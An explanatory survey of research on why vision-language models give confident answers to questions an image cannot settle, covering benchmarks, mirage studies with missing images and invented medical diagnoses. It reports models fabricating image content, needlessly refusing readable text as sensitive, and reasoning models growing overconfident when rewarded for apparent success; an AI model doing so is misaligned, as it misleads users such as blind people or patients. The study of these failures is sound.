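# Why vision-language models give detailed answers to unanswerable or ambiguous questions, and how this leads to hallucination and bias

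## What happens when a vision-language model is asked about an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and screenshots, and answer questions about medical scans. Many of their questions can't be answered from the image. For example, a label may face away from the camera, the upload may have failed, or the question may mention a dog that isn't in the picture. A person would usually point this out, but VLMs often give a full and confident answer, some of which has no basis in the image.

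Before VLMs took their present form, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) observed in *Question Relevance in VQA* that every visual question answering (VQA) system of the time returned an answer whether or not the question made sense for the image. Those systems chose from a fixed set of answers, so one could answer "What is the capital of Argentina?" with "fire hydrant". The team also asked people to compare a system that answered everything with one that flagged questions it classed as irrelevant. Raters preferred the flagging system 65.8% of the time and the other 1.6%, though about four in five of the 120 test questions were irrelevant, which favored the flagging system.

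Ray and colleagues made their mismatches by pairing images with random questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) provided mismatches from everyday life. It released 31,173 questions that blind people had asked through a phone app, each with the photograph the asker took. A blind photographer cannot check whether the photograph shows what they are asking about, and blur, bad light or a finger over the lens may have spoiled it. Ten crowd workers answered each question, and for 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image".

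### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone photographs a milk carton and asks "When does this expire?", but the date is on the side facing away from the camera.

An image encoder, which is a neural network, first turns the photograph's pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Software resizes the picture so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, and the encoder computes one vector for every square of 14 by 14 pixels. A much smaller network, the connector, then merges each block of two by two squares into a single vector and converts it to the format that the language model uses for words. A photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels is divided into 4,800 squares and ends up as 1,200 vectors. In this design, the language model gets all its information about the picture from those vectors.

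The language model receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors sit in the language model's context just as the vector of any other token would. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the answer. It picks one (under "greedy" decoding, always the most probable), appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer sequence. With *v* for the image vectors, *x* for the question and *y* for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

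P(y₀, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₀ | v, x) × P(y₁ | v, x, y₀) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₀, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the words already written as well as on the image, so an answer that begins "The milk expires on" is likely to continue with a date. The model computes these probabilities for any input, including a blurred photograph, a blank one or no image. The standard design has no separate component that checks whether the image contains the answer. "The date is not visible" is also a string of tokens, and it has to be more probable than "12 March" in the same calculation.

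Writing stops when the model picks the end-of-sequence token, a special entry in the vocabulary. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, describe this as a choice that recurs at every step between one more piece of content and the end. In a well-trained model, stopping becomes likely mainly after a full stop. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) shows how mechanical the choice is. Add a constant *b* to the score of the end-of-sequence token at every step, and under greedy decoding the answer breaks off at the first step where

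log P(end) + b ≥ log P(most probable other token).

When *b* is positive, the text before the cut doesn't change, so a short answer can be identical to a longer one up to the point where it stops.

Some models use other designs, such as Fuyu-8B, which has no pretrained image encoder and passes patches of the picture almost directly to the language model (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*). Companies with closed models publish far less about how theirs work.

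### Three stages of training

Developers usually start with an existing image encoder and language model, then join them by pretraining on image-text pairs. The combined model learns to predict the text that goes with an image, at first by adjusting only the connector between the two parts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, describes using about 67 billion tokens for this first step, then training every component on a little over two trillion more.

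Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with the responses its developer wants, such as a question about a photograph and its answer. Before this stage, the model mostly continues text and follows instructions poorly. Qwen3-VL's instruction-tuning set has about 1.2 million examples, a third of them without images.

Preference training then moves the model towards responses that people or models rated higher. In the classic version, a separate network learns to predict human rankings and scores the model's responses. The Qwen Team uses other Qwen models for much of the judging, and for open-ended questions it aims for helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. Some developers skip this stage, as Shapourian and colleagues did for the model in their report.

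### Questions an image cannot settle

A picture can fall short of a question in at least five ways, and the right response differs from one to the next.

| What is missing | Everyday question | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the right image | "Does this mole look dangerous?", after a failed upload | Say that no picture arrived and ask for it again |
| Something the question presupposes | "What colour is the dog?", with no dog in the photograph | Point out that there is no dog |
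| Sufficient evidence | "When does this expire?", with the date out of view | Say so, and suggest turning the carton |
| A single referent | "How much is that one?", about a shelf of price tags | Ask which one, or list the prices |
| Any visible sign of a personal trait | "What does she do for a living?", about a woman at a bus stop | Describe what is visible and say that it does not show her job |

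In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it was never given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also uses the term when the model is given a blank image or an unrelated scan. A wrong image can be hard to notice when it is the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

A false-premise question asks about something that is not in the image. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) point out in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* that the question itself supplies the object and asks only for a detail of it, so "brown" sounds like a responsive answer to a question about a dog that is not there. Ray and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a system should correct the premise instead. When asked what the woman is wearing in a picture of a cat, it should answer "There is no woman," because a bare refusal would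 leave the asker's mistake uncorrected.

Blur, occlusion and cropping can all leave an image with insufficient evidence. The VizWiz crowd workers used "unsuitable image" when the picture quality was too poor and "unanswerable" when the needed content was missing. The distinction is useful to the asker, who needs better light in the first case and has to point the camera somewhere else in the second. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, count a question as answerable if the image gives sufficient evidence to answer it, and sort the gaps in evidence in ordinary, unedited photographs into six categories. What counts as sufficient is partly a matter of judgment. For example, a carton with only the letters "MIL" visible is still good evidence of milk.

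A question that could refer to several things in an image is ambiguous, but it can still be answerable, because the image may show the answer to each reading. If the model refuses to answer, the user gets none of those answers. Some VizWiz users avoided this ambiguity by adding detail. One person who asked which of two bags would suit a gift specified "the small one or the tall one", but the most common VizWiz question was "What is this?"

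A sharper photograph may reveal a hidden date, but it seldom reveals attributes such as a person's occupation, religion or income. Clothing may give a hint, but a white coat could belong to a doctor, a pharmacist or a laboratory technician. A good answer can mention the coat without guessing the person's occupation.

### Hallucination, grounding, language prior, abstention

Hallucination is content in an answer that the image does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) includes both objects that contradict the image and objects whose presence nobody could verify from it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, likewise define hallucination as text that is unfaithful to the input, however fluent or reasonable it is. A correct guess is therefore still a hallucination if the image does not support it, as when the model answers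 "12 March" and that date is printed on the hidden side of the carton. Bai and colleagues divide hallucinations about objects into invented or misidentified objects, wrong attributes (including wrong counts), and wrong relations between objects in the image.

When the image doesn't provide an answer, a model often relies on its language prior, meaning what it would expect the answer to be from the text alone. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a captioning system that reported a plate of food with broccoli and a fork in a photograph that had no fork. A model given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely last word. The captioning systems that hallucinated more also tended to make this kind of text-driven error.

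Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows. A direct way to test it is to remove or swap the image and see whether the answers change. Asadi and colleagues argue that if the answers barely change, the model was not grounding them in the image. Checking whether answers are correct is a poor substitute, because a model that says a banana is "yellow" will usually be right even if it didn't use the image.

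Abstention means saying that the question cannot be answered from the image. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that abstained on every question would score 100%, so recall needs to be reported alongside the rate of false abstention, which is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. He and Chen also insist on separating unprompted abstention from a yes-or-no answer when the prompt asks whether the question is answerable.

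### Two common measures: CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to count invented objects in captions. It comes in two versions:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

CHAIR-I = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

The count covers 80 object types from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A list of synonyms maps words to these types, such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if either the image labels or the human-written captions include it.

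The paper quotes two captions for one photograph. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*" mentions three objects, and the bench is invented. "A woman is talking on a cell phone" mentions two objects, both real. One of the two captions contains an invented object, so CHAIR-S is 1/2, or 50%. One of the five object mentions is invented, so CHAIR-I is 1/5, or 20%. CIDEr, a standard score for similarity to human captions, was higher for the caption with the bench (0.87) than for the accurate one (0.54).

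CHAIR does not cover colours, actions or anything outside its 80 object types, and a caption that mentions almost nothing scores very well. Scores also change with the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Average caption length rose from 64.3 to 90.7, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

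Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present, and the other half concern absent objects chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For a picture of a laid dining table, the adversarial version might ask about a chair when none is visible.

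A model that always answers yes gets half of these questions right. LLaVA came close to this in 2023, answering yes 95.37% of the time with an accuracy of 54.43% when the absent objects were chosen randomly. That result is from the first generation of VLMs, but reporting the share of yes answers alongside accuracy is still useful for the same reason.

POPE's questions ask directly whether an object is in the image and require a yes or no answer. A false-premise question assumes the object is there, which is why Guo and colleagues treat such questions as a separate test. A model may correctly answer no to "Is there a dog in the image?" but still name a colour when asked what colour the dog is.

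## How often do models answer questions the image cannot settle?

In most published tests, most VLMs answer more than half of the questions that the image cannot settle. The rate depends heavily on the test, even for a single model. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on several sets of unanswerable questions and allowed "unanswerable" as a reply. GPT-4o identified 98% of one set as unanswerable and 36% of another.

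### Questions from blind and low-vision people

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses 600 questions from VizWiz, balanced across four kinds of request. Crowd workers judged 230 of these (38%) unanswerable by majority vote, a larger share than in VizWiz as a whole. The researchers collected answers from six VLMs of the time and from 20 people experienced in describing images for blind users. A GPT-4-based classifier then labelled each sentence, and the researchers counted an answer as an abstention if any of its sentences was labelled as stating a failure to answer.

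GPT-4V abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen-VL-Chat on 42%. The other four models (Gemini, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP) abstained on 10% to 16%. GPT-4V also often abstained mistakenly, with about a third of its abstentions on questions that the crowd had answered. The abstention count is generous, because it includes an answer that guesses "a jar of pasta sauce" and then adds that the label is illegible.

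The human describers abstained on only 57% of the 230 unanswerable questions. They answered the other 99, often ones for which a minority of the crowd had also offered an answer. They also abstained on 61 of the 370 answerable questions, where they did not recognise the object. Overall, the describers and the crowd agreed on 73% of the questions, so part of any model's shortfall on VizWiz comes from disagreement about which questions are answerable.

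Huh and colleagues report that the models' answers often contained wrong visual details, especially when the question was unanswerable. Blind readers had trouble noticing these errors. Twenty blind and low-vision evaluators rated answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the human describers as highly plausible, at 0.84 on a scale up to 1. Sighted evaluators who could see the photographs rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. In interviews, blind evaluators said they trusted answers less when they expressed uncertainty, which Gemini's short answers did less often.

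*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o in daily life for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in a sentence, and participants then asked 626 follow-up questions. The researchers judged 549 of them answerable, leaving about 12% that were not, a much smaller share than in VizWiz. Hearing the description first may have helped participants avoid unanswerable questions.

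GPT-4o still gave false information in 22.2% of its responses to the answerable questions, and it abstained on another 10.8%. Most of those abstentions had little to do with missing evidence. Nearly half involved text in the photograph, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. It refused to identify names or addresses in some people's letters but read out a participant's salary details from another letter. The researchers found that when text was unreadable, the model tended to attempt a confident answer instead of abstaining. Everyday refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of how well a model detects that it cannot see something.

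### Free answers to constructed questions

Researchers who want clearer labels write the unanswerable questions themselves. The largest such collection is Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, with 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. The questions fall into four types, which the team illustrates with a photograph of elephants by the water:

- Context-dependent questions need outside knowledge, such as why the elephants have gathered there.
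- False-premise questions contradict the picture, for example by mentioning a blizzard.
- Subjective or philosophical questions ask for a judgment, such as whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things.
- Vague questions refer to something like "the thing" without making clear what it is.

The 28 models tested refused 21.3% of the questions on average. Refusal rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, a model of similar size. Among the non-OpenAI models, size explained only about a fifth of the variation in refusal rates.

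Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the reasons models gave for refusing, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 4 to 6 meant the explanation was vague, contradicted itself or did not fit the image, and scores of 7 or more meant it was clear and well grounded. The average was 6.09. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused most often but scored lowest for its reasons and for general helpfulness, so its high refusal rate is weak evidence that it understood what was missing.

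The 21.3% average overstates the problem in ordinary use. The team kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, which removed those that models easily refuse. About a third of the remaining questions are subjective, and most models refused fewer than 5% of those. Whether they should have refused more is debatable, because someone who asks if a scene feels peaceful probably wants an opinion, and a vague question may call for a clarifying question instead of a refusal.

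In one follow-up experiment, the team added visual noise to the images for 1,000 of the questions and tested five models again. The models generally refused less often, even though the noisy images contained less usable information. The researchers suggest that enough of the picture survived to prompt a confident answer. Lowering the contrast made some models refuse more often and others less often.

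### Questions about things that are not there

Questions with false premises are a cleaner test, because the right response is seldom in doubt. In VistaQA, a 2026 benchmark of 1,157 questions, 27% ask about something absent from the image. A system must answer each question and mark the pixels that support its answer, or say that the object is absent and mark nothing. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) compare their own system with the best one previously published, which pairs GPT-5.4-Thinking with a model that outlines objects. The earlier system correctly answered 69.2% of the questions with valid premises and 39.2% of those with false ones.

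GPT-5.4-Thinking had a higher overall score than Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model paired with the same outlining tool, but was worse at detecting false premises. On the false-premise questions, GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 47.9 under VistaQA's combined measure, while Qwen3-VL-4B scored 60.7.

The choice of absent object also matters. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) paired an object in each of 258 photographs with an absent lookalike. One photograph, for example, showed a newspaper but no magazine. Ten models answered four questions about each photograph, and five of them repeated the test with a reasoning mode switched on. The averages below cover all 15 runs.

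| Question | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| Where is some randomly chosen absent object? | It is not there | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | It is not there | 43.5% |

Compared with the plain question about the newspaper, the lookalike alone lowered scores by about 20 points and the false premise alone by about 25. Together they lowered scores by 54 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Many models could therefore say that there was no magazine and still describe where it was. On the hardest question, scores ranged from 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus, which may have benefited from having selected the pairs of objects.

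Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering lowered average accuracy on the hardest question from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models tested both ways. Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy fell by half, to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra text turns weak visual cues into support for the absent object. But reasoning made both Qwen3-VL models more accurate when they were asked directly whether the lookalike was in the image.

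Models released in 2026 also fail to notice missing parts when the question doesn't presuppose that the parts are there. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. In early October 2026, they asked nine current models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible in each of 452 edited photographs and the unedited originals.

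| Model | Removed part reported as not visible | Original answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 96.2% |

When the models were wrong about a missing part, they called it "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". All nine models failed on the same 73 photographs. Three human annotators answered correctly 97.6% of the time on the edited images. The team had re-edited any photograph on which most of the annotators failed, which raises that figure.

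Luo and colleagues then told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. Every model improved, but each still made 44% to 85% of its original errors. These questions have a correct answer, "not visible", so the test measures something narrower than abstention. It is still relevant to false premises, because a model that reports the missing handlebar as clearly visible is unlikely to correct a question about the handlebar's colour.

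Missing evidence can also be textual. Some systems search a database for documents about the image and give them to the VLM along with the question. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in this setting on 2,775 cases, using only questions that models could not answer without retrieved documents. When the retrieved evidence was noisy or misleading, the models usually failed to "deflect", meaning to reply with something like "Sorry, I cannot answer".

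### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the variation comes from answer options. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, altered questions from MMBench, a standard multiple-choice test, to make a benchmark called MM-UPD. It has three settings:

- In 820 questions, the correct option is missing.
- In 919 questions, all the options come from an unrelated question.
- In 356 questions, the image comes from an unrelated question.

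A model gets credit for a pair of questions only if it answers the original correctly and rejects the altered version, so it cannot do well by rejecting everything. It must do this with the options in several different orders. The table gives the paired scores for three models when the correct option was missing. The second column shows their accuracy on the original questions, which is roughly the best paired score they could reach.

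| Model | Original questions | No way out offered | "None of the above" added | Instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored higher when given a "None of the above" option, but LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score fell by almost half. Miyai and colleagues added the option together with an instruction to reply directly with a letter, so the request for a letter may have caused the drop. The instruction in the last column told models to choose "None of the above" if every option was wrong.

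When an option is missing, the image still settles the question, so only the swapped images test how models handle missing evidence. GPT-4V's paired score was 62.4% and LLaVA-1.5's was zero when the images were swapped and the models were not offered a way to decline. All these models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing formats.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice with free answers more directly. Its 1,500 questions, including one about what a mechanical horse consumes to keep running, cover impossible objects, animals fused with machines, and fictional figures. Each question came with four wrong options, and the prompt told the model to return 5 if it considered the answer uncertain. On the questions about fictional figures, GPT-4.1 abstained 14% of the time with the options and 79% without them. Without the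 options, the abstention rate also rose from 57% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 15% to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Those jumps are probably too large, because the prompt without options still asked for an option number and 5 was the only number it mentioned. With that prompt, LLaVA abstained on over 95% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 97% of 1,000 answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 15% of the answerable questions, so its abstentions were at least selective.

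The models also had to justify each choice in one line. Sometimes they picked an option even though their justification rejected the question, as in "The premise of the question is nonsensical". Other justifications relied on resemblance (a fish tail suggested aquatic properties), scene layout, symmetry or symbolism. Saadat and colleagues blame training data in which every question has an answer, but they did not test that explanation. Their prompt put the option number before the justification, so the models generated each justification after choosing, and the justifications may reveal little about how they chose.

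Models abstain far more often when the prompt raises the possibility that a question is unanswerable. When Huh and colleagues told LLaVA to abstain if a VizWiz question was unanswerable, its abstention recall rose from 14% to 74%. Ishraq and colleagues saw a similar change with Qwen3-VL-8B on 150 false-premise questions of their own. The model rejected 68 of the premises while answering. When told not to answer but only to name anything the question assumed and the image lacked, it caught 138, with false alarms on about 4% of the valid questions.

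Even when "unanswerable" is an option, models find some kinds of missing evidence much harder to detect than others. TUBench contains 2,354 questions about photographs, code screenshots, geometry diagrams and tables. Of these, 1,151 are unanswerable, created by ten methods such as deleting a condition from a geometry problem or covering a cell in a table. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the best of 28 models, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 69.2% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the unanswerable class, the best model reached 60.5%, lower than the 65.4% it would have scored by calling every question unanswerable.

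On the photographs, GPT-4o had the most trouble when the answer lay outside the frame, recognising 36% of these questions as unanswerable. An example is whether a partly visible building has fewer than five floors when the photograph shows three. GPT-4o recognised 50% of the unanswerable questions when another object hid the answer, and 87% when the image gave no indication of the answer, such as whether a street sign lights up at night.

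He and colleagues also measured how much easier it is to recognise a question as unanswerable when the image is unrelated to it. GPT-4o recognised 60% of 50 unanswerable questions when they were paired with their original photographs. The figure rose to 88% when each photograph was replaced with a similar one that lacked some of the objects in the question, and to 98% with random images. Ray and colleagues used random pairing to build their 2016 test, as did Miyai and colleagues for the swapped-image part of MM-UPD. A model that scores well on such pairs can still fail to recognise an unanswerable question when the photograph shows almost everything needed to answer it.

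A test question's wording or image alone can also reveal that it is unanswerable. He and Chen checked for this by training small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One probe used only the question and its answer options, and the other used only the image. If a benchmark requires both the question and the image, each probe should score little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

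| Benchmark | Text-only probe: average | Text-only probe: best subclass | Image-only probe: average | Image-only probe: best subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.17% | 99.84% | 54.37% | 74.71% |
| TUBench | 68.71% | 77.93% | 60.88% | 99.67% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.04% | 61.46% | 52.59% | 58.09% |

MM-UPD's high text-only figure is unsurprising because many of its questions come with answer options from another question, a mismatch anyone can spot without the picture. TUBench's near-perfect image-only result comes from its tables, where a covered cell marks the unanswerable version. In UNK-VQA, a 2024 dataset of images altered to make questions about them unanswerable, it was much harder to tell from the text or image alone which questions were unanswerable.

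Models do not necessarily use a shortcut that a trained probe can find. He and colleagues had already tested this for the tables by covering cells that did not matter to the question. The models did about as well on those tables as on the untouched ones, so they were not treating every covered cell as a sign that the question was unanswerable. No similar check exists for the text cues in MM-UPD, which could have raised its scores. He and Chen built a benchmark of unedited photographs and filtered out questions with telltale wording. Both probes fell to chance on it, and models that received only the image and the question abstained on just 11% to 16% of the unanswerable questions.

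## Why do models describe images they were never given?

A question about a missing image should be the easiest kind of unanswerable question to recognise, because noticing that there is no image takes no visual skill, but models often describe a picture anyway. Ordinary training does little to discourage this. The question alone often predicts the answer, and training data normally pair every question with its image, so models aren't penalised for what they write without one.

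### The Stanford study

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University put together 200 questions that each refer to an image, and sent them to models without the images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, licence plates, circuit diagrams, satellite views and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The team added no instructions except "Answer based on the image" where a question could be mistaken for a general one, such as what phase the moon is in.

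GPT-5 then classified each response by whether it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, some with reasoning both on and off. They gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories.

That figure may be somewhat too high. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used the same judging instructions with a smaller judge model, GPT-4o mini, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The judge caught 96% of the mirages that the annotators identified, but the annotators agreed with only 48% of those it reported. But some of those inputs were wrong images, and a judge that receives only the text can mistake a correct description of a wrong image for a mirage. Phantom-0 has no images, so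 this error should affect its rates less.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Researchers often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" because it improves scores when there is an image. When Asadi and colleagues added it to Phantom-0, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. But in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an instruction about evidence lowered the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 31.2%. That study used blank or wrong images, so the model had something to check.

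The Stanford team sent its questions through the programming interfaces that software developers use. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often, which suggests they have extra safeguards. But when the team added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the message, the apps' mirage rates rose to similar levels. Software can add a line like that automatically, so a failed upload might also produce a message that lists an attachment but contains no image.

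The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reported that newer versions of a model tended to have higher mirage rates than older ones. Asadi and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the rate can be higher for the newest versions.

### What the invented images contained

The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as ninety-eight. When asked to transcribe a note, it wrote "Remember to check the expiration date of the milk before drinking it."

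Different models also gave different answers to the same question. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue with its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle with branching fibres. When asked to name an object in the sky, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon, and each cited features such as rings or craters. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have no sign that the model had never been given an image.

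Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, using "hallucination" only for invented details about an input that exists. Under the broader definition, a mirage is the extreme case of hallucination, in which the model invents the whole image.

To see which medical images a model invents, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a skin mole, a heart tracing (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They ran each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's choice among probable words. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease were considerably more common in total. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

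The request's wording probably contributed. It stated that one image was attached, referred to "my" scan and asked for a "final diagnosis". People usually have scans because a doctor suspects something, so someone who makes this request is more likely to have a disease, even before anyone looks at the image. The study has no neutrally worded version for comparison. In Phantom-0, where the request asked only for an interpretation and any abnormal findings, GPT-5 described a nonexistent chest X-ray as clear. Either result could harm a patient whose upload failed, by causing a needless emergency or giving false reassurance.

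### Benchmark scores without images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images or video frames removed and the prompts unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the visuals. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

The paper also gives the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). The last two columns below follow from those counts.

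| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
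| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, in every combination they tested, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, whose score more than doubled with images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model may have used the images better, or it may have declined to answer more often without them.

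Lucky guesses also raise the share of its score that a model keeps without images. MicroVQA offers five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting that from GPT-5.1's scores with and without images lowers its share from 71% to 57%. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

Even after that correction, the questions contain many clues to their answers. To measure how much these clues help, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA with the images removed. ReXVQA is a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, the model outperformed all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the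 reference explanations. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison is a poor test of medical skill. It does show that a model can do very well on ReXVQA by learning which answers tend to go with which questions, though not that the other VLMs ignored the X-rays. The result also means that a convincing explanation is little evidence that a model used the image.

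When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects and lower in five, with two ties. The questions contained the same clues either way, so the team suggests that the model uses more of them when it answers as if it had an image. But the added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write a reason for its choice, so the wording may explain some of the difference, and the team tested no other model.

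The result matters for benchmark design because researchers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking models to guess without it, and that method would miss some of them. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which runs the models without images or any warning that they are missing, then removes every question that at least one model gets right. It removed about three-quarters of the questions in each benchmark in the table, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the benchmarks.

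B-Clean also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed at random on MicroVQA, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, compared with the 77% that B-Clean removed. B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats those answers when given the image will score close to zero. This helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, lower than random guessing. The team therefore recommends using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

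### OpenAI's missing-image test

Seven months before the Stanford study, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported a much lower rate for GPT-5. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, including questions about images that were not available, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI had found that reasoning models can learn to be overconfident when training rewards only apparent success.

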